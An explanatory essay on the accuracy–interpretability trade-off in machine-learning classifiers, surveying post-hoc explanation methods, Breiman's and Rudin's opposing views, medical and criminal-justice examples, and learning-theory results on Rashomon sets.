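# Does Interpretability Cost Accuracy in Neural Classifiers?

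## What does it mean to say that interpretability costs accuracy?

The accuracy–interpretability trade-off is the idea, widespread in machine learning, that a classifier people can understand must predict less accurately than one they can't. Fazelpour (2024) points out in *Disciplining Deliberation* that statisticians discussed it well before today's neural networks. Whether the trade-off is real matters in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where someone has to answer for each decision. If it is real, a hospital that insists on a model its doctors can understand accepts some extra wrong diagnoses. Otherwise, choosing a model they can't understand sacrifices the ability to check it without any gain in accuracy.

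### Classifiers and neural networks

A classifier is a rule that takes a list of features describing a case and outputs a label, which assigns the case to one of a fixed set of classes. In Fazelpour's example of content moderation, the features describe a social media post and the label indicates whether the post contains offensive language. Most two-class classifiers first compute a score, then label the case positive if the score is above a decision threshold.

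A learning algorithm searches a set of candidate models for the one with the lowest loss on past cases with known labels. The loss is a number that grows as a model's predictions get further from those labels.

A neural network is a classifier built in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and applies a non-linear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results feed the next layer, and the last layer produces the score. Training usually begins with random weights. The algorithm runs a batch of labelled cases through the network, computes the loss, uses calculus to find how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times.

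A network with enough weights can fit its training cases almost perfectly, including their accidental patterns, so its performance on those cases is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. Developers therefore set some labelled cases aside before training and measure performance only on these. Usually they split one dataset at random, so the test cases share the quirks of the training cases. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a model of pneumonia deaths that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. In the records they did die less often, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The mistake would raise the model's score on a test drawn from the same records, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would endanger those patients. Someone who could read the model would have a chance of catching the mistake.

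Neural networks are hard to interpret. A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, concludes that no human can follow the exact path from input to output. Anyone with the network's file can look up every weight, but the effect of one weight depends on so many others that knowing its value is of little use.

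### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One response is to restrict the form of the model before training so that a person can follow the result. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for humans to understand. A model too large or complicated for a person to follow is a black box. The paper also applies that term to formulas that a company keeps secret, but a secret formula may be simple, and secrecy does not affect how well it predicts.

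The other response is to keep the black box unchanged and use a separate method to explain it afterwards, which is called post-hoc explanation. LIME, a popular post-hoc method, explains a single prediction by varying the case's features slightly, recording how the black box's output changes, and fitting a small linear model to the results. The coefficients of the linear model serve as the explanation. SHAP, LIME's main rival, divides a prediction among the features by averaging what each feature adds to different subsets of the others.

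A post-hoc explanation doesn't change the black box's predictions, so it doesn't directly reduce performance. But the demand for certain kinds of insight can reduce it indirectly. Fazelpour notes that a demand for reliable confidence intervals, for example, may lead developers to choose the models that supply them most readily.

The main danger is that the explanation is wrong about the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that some error is inevitable, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box redundant. An explanation can also match most of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation based on race could reproduce most of the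 predictions even though the model doesn't use race. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it looks reasonable to a reader and faithful if it reflects what the model computes. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg.

Explanations go wrong much more often on some datasets than on others. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), SHAP and LIME each failed a faithfulness check 6% of the time on Californian house prices, but on wine quality SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) added up the feature effects that an explanation reports and checked how well the sum reproduced the model on unseen cases. SHAP did better on real data with dependent features, but slightly worse than the older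 partial dependence plot where the features were independent.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit. It calls an explanation informative to someone who already knows the model's prediction for a case if the functions that share both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than those that share the prediction alone. Complexity here is roughly how well a set of functions can fit random noise. A gradient (the slope of the output with respect to each feature) is uninformative about a function known only to be differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative about a decision tree of unrestricted size. SHAP becomes informative once the person knows that the tree is shallow. Developers can instead enrich the explanation, for example by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a neighbourhood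 of the case. Without such an addition, explaining single predictions does not avoid the trade-off, because the explanation is informative only if the model is restricted.

### Ways for a model to be readable

In the strictest sense, which Lipton calls simulatability, a model is interpretable if a person can take its inputs and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Rudin gives the example of a model that the CORELS algorithm learned from records in Broward County, Florida. Its only rules are to predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and to predict no arrest for everybody else.

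A model can also be readable part by part, which Lipton calls decomposability. The standard example is the generalised additive model, or GAM, which adds up one plotted curve per feature and sometimes a few terms for pairs of features. A doctor looking at a GAM for pneumonia could inspect the term for asthma without working through the rest of the sum. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) use the same terms to classify the methods in their benchmark, listing decision trees as simulatable and GAMs and logistic regression as decomposable. Neither label guarantees that a particular model is easy to interpret. Lipton notes that a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also warns that the weight a linear model gives to vaccination when predicting flu may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other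 features include signs of old age or weak immunity.

A single pixel means nothing on its own, so researchers working with images have looked for readable structure inside the network, in units that match named concepts. For example, a concept bottleneck model given a photograph of a bird first predicts attributes such as wing colour and bill shape, then predicts the species from those attribute scores alone. A person can follow the step from attributes to species, but the layers that find the attributes in the pixels remain opaque. The explanation also depends on the scores accurately measuring the named attributes. *Clarity* (2026), which compares models of this kind on photographs of birds and of scenes, found that some with competitive accuracy were much less precise about the concepts.

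### Measuring predictive performance

In this debate, "accuracy" often means predictive performance in general, which has several measures. Most of them start from a table that sorts the test cases by their true and predicted labels. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) uses a table of 1,000 cases, which could be patients, 100 of whom have a disease.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
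|---|---|---|---|
| **Actually positive** | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| **Actually negative** | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 900 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 890 / 1,000 = 0.89.
- Precision is the share of predicted positives that really are positive: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 170 = 0.47.
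- Recall is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 0.80.
- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 270 = 0.59.

All four depend on the decision threshold. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, since it uses the scores directly. It is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half:

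AUC = (pairs in which the positive case scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of positives × number of negatives)

Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the six possible pairs, the positive case scores higher in four and ties in one, so the AUC is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. These measures can rank the same two models differently, so anyone who claims that interpretability costs accuracy has to say which measure they used.

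### Three claims under one name

The cost of interpretability on a task is the performance of the best black-box model minus that of the best interpretable model. It is negative if the interpretable model wins. Even with this definition, people who say that interpretability costs accuracy may have any of three claims in mind:

- **The usual-gap claim:** on most tasks, the best interpretable model predicts less well than the best black box.
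- **The within-family claim:** inside one family of models, a tighter limit on size or form lowers performance.
- **The necessity claim:** a cost is unavoidable, so no interpretable model can match the best black box.

The within-family claim can hold even when there is no gap, as five invented models for a single task illustrate. Four are CORELS-style rule lists and one is a neural network. In this example, a person can follow at most twelve rules.

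| Model | What a person must follow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| List A | 2 rules | 82% |
| List B | 4 rules | 86% |
| List C | 8 rules | 89% |
| List D | 12 rules | 90% |
| Neural network | 50,000 weights | 90% |

Each cut in the number of rules lowers accuracy, and list A is eight points less accurate than list D. But list D is as accurate as the network, so interpretability costs no accuracy on this task. If most tasks were like this one, the usual-gap claim would be false, but the within-family claim would still be true on each of them.

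A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other available model is better on accuracy or readability without being worse on the other. Here the frontier consists of the four lists. The network is not on it because list D is more readable and at least as accurate. If the network's accuracy rose to 93%, it would join the frontier and the cost would become three points, although the lists would not have changed. How steeply accuracy falls from D to A is therefore no evidence about the gap between D and the network. The cost does depend on which models count as readable. With the original numbers and a limit of four rules, list B would be the best interpretable model and the cost would be four points.

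Some learning algorithms build in the within-family trade-off. CORELS minimises the share of training examples misclassified plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. Rudin explains that λ = 0.01 means giving up one percentage point of training accuracy to save one rule. If the training errors matched those in the table, CORELS would select list B at that setting, because its total of 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18 is lower than the totals for C (0.19), A (0.20) and D (0.22). If λ were lowered to 0.002, it would select D.

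Real systems show the same slope. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes KernelICL, a classifier for tables whose prediction works like a weighted vote of the training examples. Users can make each prediction easier to inspect by concentrating the vote on fewer examples, but taking this far lowers average accuracy across 55 datasets. However, a nearest-neighbour version of KernelICL was about five percentage points more accurate than an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier at similar concentration, so a model can be well below the frontier for reasons unrelated to its readability.

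Researchers who deny the trade-off often accept the within-family claim. Rudin and colleagues write that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity (smallness), particularly in extremely small models, but in the same passage they deny that there is evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The two statements are consistent because the smallest readable model is seldom the best one. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) rejects the usual-gap claim and argues that having both accuracy and interpretability is the norm.

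The claim that interpretability *necessarily* costs accuracy is the easiest to refute, since one task without a cost is enough. This is the claim Rudin calls a "myth". Fazelpour argues that if the interpretable models are a subset of all the candidates, the best interpretable model cannot have a lower loss than the best candidate overall, but the two can be equal. A cost appears only if no interpretable model belongs to the Rashomon set, the group of models whose performance is within a small margin of the best. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) shows case by case that each possible relation between accuracy and interpretability can arise.

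The remaining claim is that interpretable models are usually less accurate. Only measurements on many tasks can settle it, and only if researchers put equal effort into the interpretable models and the black boxes. Rudin asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference to interpretability. Putting too little effort into the black box would have the opposite effect and understate any loss of accuracy.

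## Who holds that there is a trade-off, and who denies it?

### Readable models as weaker predictors

The statistician Leo Breiman made an early case that interpretable models are usually less accurate. At the time, most statisticians assumed that a simple formula, such as a linear regression, had generated their data, and they estimated its coefficients. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Breiman urged them to judge models by how well they predict unseen cases. He accepted that this would make their models harder to interpret, since accurate prediction generally requires complex methods, and he called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma".

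Breiman's main evidence was a comparison of single decision trees with random forests, a method he had developed himself. A forest consists of perhaps 100 trees, each built with some randomness, and predicts the class that gets the most votes. The single trees came from CART, an algorithm he and three colleagues had published in 1984. The forests made fewer errors on all ten datasets, but the size of the gap varied widely.

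| Dataset | Errors of a single tree | Errors of a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He knew the value of a readable model, having once shown Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One branch singled out a slow district, and afterward he heard a judge say he had always known that district was dragging its feet. Even so, Breiman advised statisticians to get an accurate model first and then try to understand why it works, the same order that post-hoc explanation follows.

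Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, objected in a comment on the essay. He had built a readable scorecard that slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, sides with Hoadley and argues that Breiman counted only linear models and CART trees as simple. A linear model has to change the score by the same amount for every extra year of age, whereas a GAM can let the predicted risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off. CART picks its splits by rules of thumb without optimising the whole tree, so it may miss a better tree of the same size.

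Rudin's reply weakens Breiman's table as evidence about readable models in general, but it doesn't show that better trees would have closed the gap on his ten datasets. Rudin herself had earlier noted that one company's optimised trees reportedly often did no better than CART's.

In medicine, researchers have had to choose between an accurate model and a readable one. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. On one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression. A set of readable rules had linked asthma to low risk, a misleading pattern that arose because asthma patients received unusually aggressive care, and the researchers assumed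 that the network had learned it too. They knew several ways to repair that mistake, but worried that the network had learned others that nobody could see, for example that pregnant women are at low risk, if they too receive such care.

Caruana and colleagues begin their paper by stating that a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility must "often" be made. Their own results point the other way. They tested GAMs on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the old project, and on a much larger dataset for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs:

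| Model | Type | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Readable | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | Readable | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GAM with pairwise terms | Readable | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | Black box | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (boosted trees) | Black box | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GAM with pairwise terms beat both black boxes on pneumonia and came within 0.0002 of the better one on readmission. The comparison did not include a neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the best GAM. The new tests did not include the dataset on which the network had led by 0.09. There is also some doubt about how readable these GAMs are, because the pneumonia model has 56 terms and the readmission data have thousands of features. A doctor can check any single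 curve but would struggle to take in the whole model.

Caruana's later view is clear from the title of a talk, "Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models", by Caruana (2022).

Many people associate the trade-off with a chart from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's call for research proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with the most accurate methods often being the least explainable. The programme's manager showed a chart of this idea at a briefing for applicants the next day. The chart, from the slides in Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, plots about a dozen kinds of model by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning is at the accurate but opaque end, and decision trees are at the explainable but less accurate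 end.

DARPA treated the tension between explainability and performance as one that could be overcome. It wanted to fund new techniques that would make models more explainable while keeping their performance high, which would be pointless if every gain in one meant a loss in the other.

### Rudin's objections

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019) is the best-known attack on the trade-off. She reprints the DARPA chart and objects that it isn't based on data. Its axes have no units, and nobody has said which algorithms and dataset would produce its curve. She adds that anyone can create such a curve artificially by removing parts of a complex model until its accuracy drops. That would support only the within-family claim.

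The objection is correct, though Gunning's slides do label explainability as "notional". The chart illustrated a belief, so it isn't evidence for that belief when other people cite it.

Published experiments often do show gaps. Rudin's explanation is that journals and conferences tend to reject papers that report little or no improvement, which gives researchers a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. On ordinary tabular data, she writes, tuning one algorithm differently can change its performance more than switching to another algorithm. This is a good reason to distrust small gaps, whichever kind of model is more accurate.

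Her positive claim is narrower than her title suggests. It concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income. On such data, she argues, there is often no significant difference between complex classifiers and much simpler ones once someone has prepared the data well. She gives two examples of very different value:

- **COMPAS**, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, takes more than 130 factors into account. The short CORELS rule list performs about as well on data from Broward County. But Rudin also explains that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that secrecy and a long questionnaire gained nothing. It doesn't test a readable model against a complicated one.
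- **The FICO challenge** of 2018 asked entrants to build a black box that predicts credit default and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes, and this time the black boxes really were hard to follow.

Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains for images, and that interpretability is much harder to define for them. She believes researchers can still build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy. Her example is a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored parts of training images. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was derived from.

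Rudin's last objection is that a readable model can improve accuracy, because people who understand it notice errors in the data. She learned this from a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, including manhole fires and explosions. The data included dispatchers' typed notes and nineteenth-century cable records. When the team tested algorithms on the same version of the dataset, their performance differed by at most 1%. But power engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data and drop false assumptions. Performance then improved significantly, and the most accurate models the team found were small ones with meaningful features.

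Rudin tells the story more dramatically in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. She says the first black box she tried was "a disaster" that led her to suggest senseless repairs, and that the readable models later became far more accurate than the black boxes had been. But this compares black boxes trained before the data were corrected with readable models trained afterward. A black box can also learn from corrected data, so a fair test would train both kinds of model on the same version. Rudin's 2025 essay suggests the black box would have had no advantage, since complex methods gave no improvement over logistic regression whatever the team did. Using a readable model therefore sacrificed almost no accuracy, and the gain came from correcting the data. The readable model made those corrections possible, though, and a team that had tried only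 black boxes might never have found the errors.

Her view of where readable models suffice has shifted somewhat. In 2019 her criterion was mainly whether the data had meaningful features. In the 2025 essay and the 2026 interview it is whether the data are noisy, meaning that the same features can go with different outcomes. Two borrowers with identical records may behave differently, whereas the contents of a photograph determine whether it shows a chair. She argues that data on loans, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support a complex model, but she grants that huge neural networks dominate vision and language.

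The 2019 version and the newer argument usually lead to the same conclusion about a problem, but not always. Predicting from an X-ray whether a patient will be alive in five years is a noisy problem whose features are pixels. Under the 2019 version, a black box might well be needed because the features are pixels. Under the newer argument, the noise gives some hope for a simple model, provided that someone can define one for pixels.

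### Effort, domain and risk

Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, accept much of this criticism but think Rudin is too optimistic about difficult domains. She argues that if a black box finds a useful pattern in the data, a readable model might find and use the same one. They reply that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for image recognition and language processing, and performance stayed inadequate until networks learned their own features from large amounts of data. People recognise faces easily but can't describe, in terms of pixels, what they are looking for. Even if they could describe some of the features, there may be too many to encode by hand.

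This is strong evidence about images and text. It says little about loan applications, where the columns of the table already are the features.

Crook and colleagues also argue that a fair comparison allows the same effort for both kinds of model. Rudin admits that readable models can be expensive to build, because someone who knows the domain has to decide what would make a model interpretable there, and the algorithm then has to solve a harder optimisation problem. She thinks the expense is worthwhile in high-stakes decisions, since an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. Crook and colleagues agree, but reply that a team with a black box could spend the same time reverse-engineering it. They add that even if a large Rashomon set contains a readable model, someone still has to find it.

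They therefore restate the trade-off to include time. For some real tasks, a developer with a fixed amount of time can raise performance only by giving up explainability, but more time may allow the developer to improve both. They illustrate this with an idealised three-dimensional surface, which is based on no more data than DARPA's chart. Rudin could accept their claim, since it covers only some tasks and she denies that a trade-off is *always* present.

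They think the weight each goal deserves depends on the moral, financial and reputational risks, and they suggest that explainability may matter most in court and performance in medicine. The pneumonia project is a counterexample from medicine. Its researchers gave up accuracy because patients' lives were at risk.

### Whether the choice requires moral values

Many philosophers hold that choosing between accuracy and interpretability requires a moral judgement, since either choice can harm people. In a recent draft, *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that the facts of a task can sometimes settle the choice. They say they know of no proof that the trade-off exists, whereas mathematicians have proved that certain measures of fairness conflict.

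They define a trade-off as a case where nobody can have both goods at once, and where the choice between them is hard because each option is better in some respect but neither is better overall. If either condition fails, no moral judgement is necessary. They argue that rearrest prediction fails the first condition, because Rudin's rule list is both readable and as accurate as COMPAS. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, fails the second. Scientists use its predictions as hypotheses to test by experiment, and they are far from understanding how proteins fold, so for now accuracy clearly comes first.

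The AlphaFold example shows that people can agree to accept an opaque model, but their agreement doesn't reduce the accuracy lost by making a model interpretable. Agreement is easy partly because experiments can catch the model's errors, a check that hospitals often lack. Grote and Buchholz also discuss a network that classifies lesions in mammograms by comparing them with stored examples, and report that its accuracy is close to the state of the art. If "close" means a few more missed cancers, someone has to make a moral decision about whether a doctor's ability to check the model justifies them. Grote and Buchholz leave out foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, because they consider even the accuracy of these models too poorly defined.

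### What would count against each side

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because writers have different kinds of data in mind. Breiman's essay ranges from medical tables to handwritten digits. Rudin's strongest claims are about noisy tabular data, and Crook and colleagues take their best examples from images, language and games. Hardly anyone disputes that large networks beat decision trees at recognising photographs. People still disagree about whether there is a trade-off on tabular data, and whether a network with a readable structure can be as accurate as an ordinary one on images and text.

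| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Breiman: complex models generally predict better | Well-optimised trees and GAMs match tuned forests and networks on most datasets |
| Rudin: on noisy tables with meaningful features, readable models do about as well | Black boxes stay clearly ahead on many such tables, after equal effort on both sides and with the same corrected data |
| Crook and colleagues: with limited time, some tasks force a choice | Developers routinely build readable models that match black boxes in the same time, even for images and text |
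| Grote and Buchholz: the facts can settle the choice in well-specified tasks | Experts agree on a task's purpose and on both models' error rates, and still disagree about which model to use |

Rudin has proposed requiring any organisation that introduces a black-box model for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. Those reports would provide some of this evidence.

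Supporters of readable models can try to explain away a loss by saying that nobody searched hard enough for a better model, and supporters of black boxes can blame poor tuning. Some algorithms limit the first excuse. When CORELS runs to completion, it proves that no other rule list built from the same conditions has a better combination of training error and length. If that list does much worse than a black box on unseen cases, searching further among equally short lists is unlikely to help, and supporters of readable models have to try longer lists, better features or another kind of model.

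## When should a limit on the model cost accuracy in theory?

Learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model fitted to past cases will do on new ones, gives conditions under which an interpretable model should be less accurate than a black box. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy apply it to this question in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone can label each candidate model as interpretable or not. Requiring interpretability then means searching only the models labeled interpretable.

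### Approximation error and estimation error

H is the full set of candidate models, and H_I is the set of interpretable ones. For example, H might contain all decision trees, and H_I only those with at most eight leaves. A model's risk is the probability that it mislabels a new case, so a risk of 0.10 means 90% accuracy. Developers can't observe risk directly, so in the simplest account of learning, they pick the model that makes the fewest errors on the training cases. This often isn't the model with the lowest risk in the set, because one with higher risk may fit those cases better by luck.

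The risk of the chosen model is the sum of two parts:

- **Approximation error** is the lowest risk of any model in the set.
- **Estimation error** is the extra risk that comes from choosing a model on limited data and missing the best one.

Restricting the search to H_I can never lower the approximation error, because H contains every model in H_I. But estimation error may fall, because with a smaller set the developer is less likely to choose a model that fits the training data only by chance. The accuracy lost to interpretability is the rise in approximation error minus the fall in estimation error, so it can be positive, zero or negative.

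Suppose the best model in H has a risk of 0.10 and the best in H_I has a risk of 0.12.

| | All models (H) | Interpretable models (H_I) |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Estimation error with little data | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| **Risk with little data** | **0.16** | **0.14** |
| Estimation error with much data | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| **Risk with much data** | **0.105** | **0.122** |

With little data, the interpretable model's risk is two percentage points lower than the black box's. H contains a better model, but the developer has too few cases to find it. With much data, the interpretable model's risk is 1.7 points higher. If estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, a dataset four times as large as the small one would halve the estimation errors to 0.03 for the black box and 0.01 for the interpretable model, and both would have a risk of 0.13. With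 more data than that, the black box has the lower risk, and the gap approaches two points as the data grow.

Whether a training set is large depends on how flexible the set of models is. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way. Straight lines can divide three points in a plane in every way, as long as the points aren't in a row, but they can't do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. With m training cases, the estimation error is very likely to be below a constant times √(VC dimension / m). H_I can't have a higher VC dimension than H, so its bound is no higher. Once m is far larger than the VC dimension of H, though, both estimation errors are tiny, so the restriction can reduce estimation error very little.

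A more flexible class of models can even have the smaller bound on estimation error. If some model in the class makes almost no errors, the estimation error can shrink in proportion to VC dimension / m, without the square root. With 10,000 training cases, and leaving out constants, the bound is 400 / 10,000 = 0.04 for a black-box class with a VC dimension of 400 that can label nearly everything correctly. For a readable class with a VC dimension of 100 that can't, it is √(100 / 10,000) = 0.10. On a task like this, the readable class may be worse on both kinds of error.

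All these bounds describe the worst case, so they are a poor guide to large neural networks. A network with a million weights can have a VC dimension above a million. With 50,000 training cases, √(1,000,000 / 50,000) is about 4.5, which is useless as a bound because no error rate can exceed 1. Yet such networks often do well on new cases. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the model a developer ends up with may generalise much better than the worst case. The split into two kinds of error still holds for large networks, but we can't use the VC dimension to work out how big their estimation error is or to infer that a readable model will overfit less.

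The theory also requires that people decide which models are interpretable without looking at the training data. Suppose an analyst fits a GAM, finds a curve implausible, then changes the features and refits until the result makes sense. She has in effect searched every version she might have accepted. That set may be much larger than any one class of small GAMs, so the guarantee for a small class no longer applies. She could avoid the problem by judging the models on separate data. But the theory doesn't cover reading a fitted model and then revising it, which is what Rudin recommends.

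### How much a readable class leaves out

With plenty of data, the cost depends on whether a readable model can come close to the pattern in the labels. Bressan (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studies this for decision trees whose questions come from a fixed family, such as "is this feature above that value?" For any such family and any pattern, exactly one of three things is true:

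- Trees can't get arbitrarily close to the pattern, however deep they are.
- Trees can get as close as anyone likes, but no general formula gives a depth that will be enough for a chosen accuracy.
- A single fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy and every distribution of cases.

The theorem rules out a fourth possibility, in which the depth needed grows at a predictable rate as the required accuracy rises. If someone can guarantee even a slightly useful limit on depth in advance, a constant depth is enough.

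That constant may still be far too large for a reader. Imagine 20 yes/no features, with every combination equally common, and a label that is positive when the number of yeses is odd. A tree of depth 20 gets every case right but needs about a million leaves. A tree of depth five is right only half the time, because even knowing 19 of the answers doesn't help predict the label. A neural network can represent the rule exactly, so limiting the developer to shallow trees lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. But the rule is easy to understand, and if the developer counted rules of this kind as interpretable, the limit would not lower accuracy.

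The cost may also depend on whether users need labels or trustworthy scores. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer and treats geometrically simple scores as interpretable. A decision tree divides the space of cases into boxes, and its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a box. Kumar's measure of complexity grows as a function bends more sharply and is infinite for a jump, so no network of finite complexity can reproduce the tree's output exactly. Such a network can still reproduce the labels of a box, because a smooth score can cross the decision threshold exactly at the edges.

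In this case simplicity doesn't conflict with accuracy, but it does conflict with pushing the scores close to 0 and 1. In Kumar's experiments on artificial data, complexity also rises as the scores get closer to the tree's output. The proofs don't extend to deeper networks, which can build sharp boundaries in other ways.

### When a good readable model exists but is hard to find

So far we have assumed that the developer can always find the model with the fewest training errors. In practice the search may take too long, and the algorithm may return a model with more errors. Dziugaite and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy "optimisation error" and illustrate it with a textbook example in which requiring the model to be a readable formula turns an easy learning problem into an intractable one.

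The formula has three terms joined by "or", and each term is a list of conditions joined by "and". A medical version might flag a patient who has (fever and cough) or (chest pain and no injury) or (low oxygen). If there are n yes/no features and some formula of this form labels every case correctly, then a number of training cases roughly proportional to n is enough to determine a good one. But no algorithm can reliably find such a formula in time that grows only as a power of n, unless the widely held conjecture in computer science that RP and NP differ is false.

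The problem becomes easy if the developer accepts a longer formula. For example, "(a and b) or c or d" is the same as "(a or c or d) and (b or c or d)". Any three-term formula can likewise become a long list of triples joined by "and", where each triple takes one condition from each term. An algorithm can start with every possible triple and delete those that are false for some positive training case. The remaining triples form a formula that labels all the training cases correctly.

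The result is much harder to read. Each of the n features can be present or absent, which gives 2n possible conditions and (2n)³ possible triples, or eight million with 100 features. The algorithm also needs training cases in proportion to about n³ instead of n, because it searches a larger class. The approximation error is zero either way, so requiring the readable form does not lower the best achievable accuracy. Developers who require the readable form need far less data, but their computation may never finish.

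This result shows that failing to find a readable model doesn't prove that none exists. But it concerns the hardest cases as n grows, and real problems are often much easier. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report that a modern tree algorithm took 8.1 seconds to find a seven-leaf tree for the 23 features in FICO's loan data.

### Many good models, some of them simple

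Rudin's group argues that on many datasets, restricting the choice to simple models adds almost no approximation error. The argument starts from the Rashomon set, the models within a small margin of the best. If this set contains many different models, the group reasons, some of them are likely to be simple. On the FICO data, boosted trees reached an accuracy of 72.3%, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, logistic regression 73.1% and a readable two-layer additive model 73.8%. These differences are within the variation between test sets. The seven-leaf tree reached about 72%. The models also relied on different features, so they weren't all versions of one solution.

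*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) quantifies this using the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that belong to its Rashomon set. Suppose a complex class has 100,000 models and a ratio of 1%, and the simple class is a random sample of it. The chance that k sampled models all fall outside the Rashomon set is roughly 0.99 to the power k, which is about 0.5% for k = 526, so a simple class of that size will almost certainly include a model from the set. If the ratio is 0.1%, the simple class needs 5,156 models for the same chance.

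Semenova, Rudin and Parr admit that nobody would choose a simple class at random. Rule lists and small trees share a form, and they might all sit in a part of the larger class where no model is good. A further theorem therefore replaces random sampling with two conditions:

- Every good complex model has a simple model close to it, at a distance of at most δ.
- The loss is smooth, meaning that two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most Kδ for some constant K.

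A simple model within δ of the best complex one then has a loss at most Kδ higher, so it belongs to the Rashomon set if Kδ is within the margin. A larger Rashomon set can hold more non-overlapping balls of radius δ, and each ball contains at least one simple model, so the number of good simple models grows with the size of the set.

The argument depends mostly on the condition that simple models lie close to complex ones. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since a simple model that closely imitates the best black box must have a similar error. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues defend the condition by pointing out that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, and that shallow trees can approximate deep ones. But the equivalent tree may be much too deep to read, and in the example of odd and even counts no shallow tree does better than chance.

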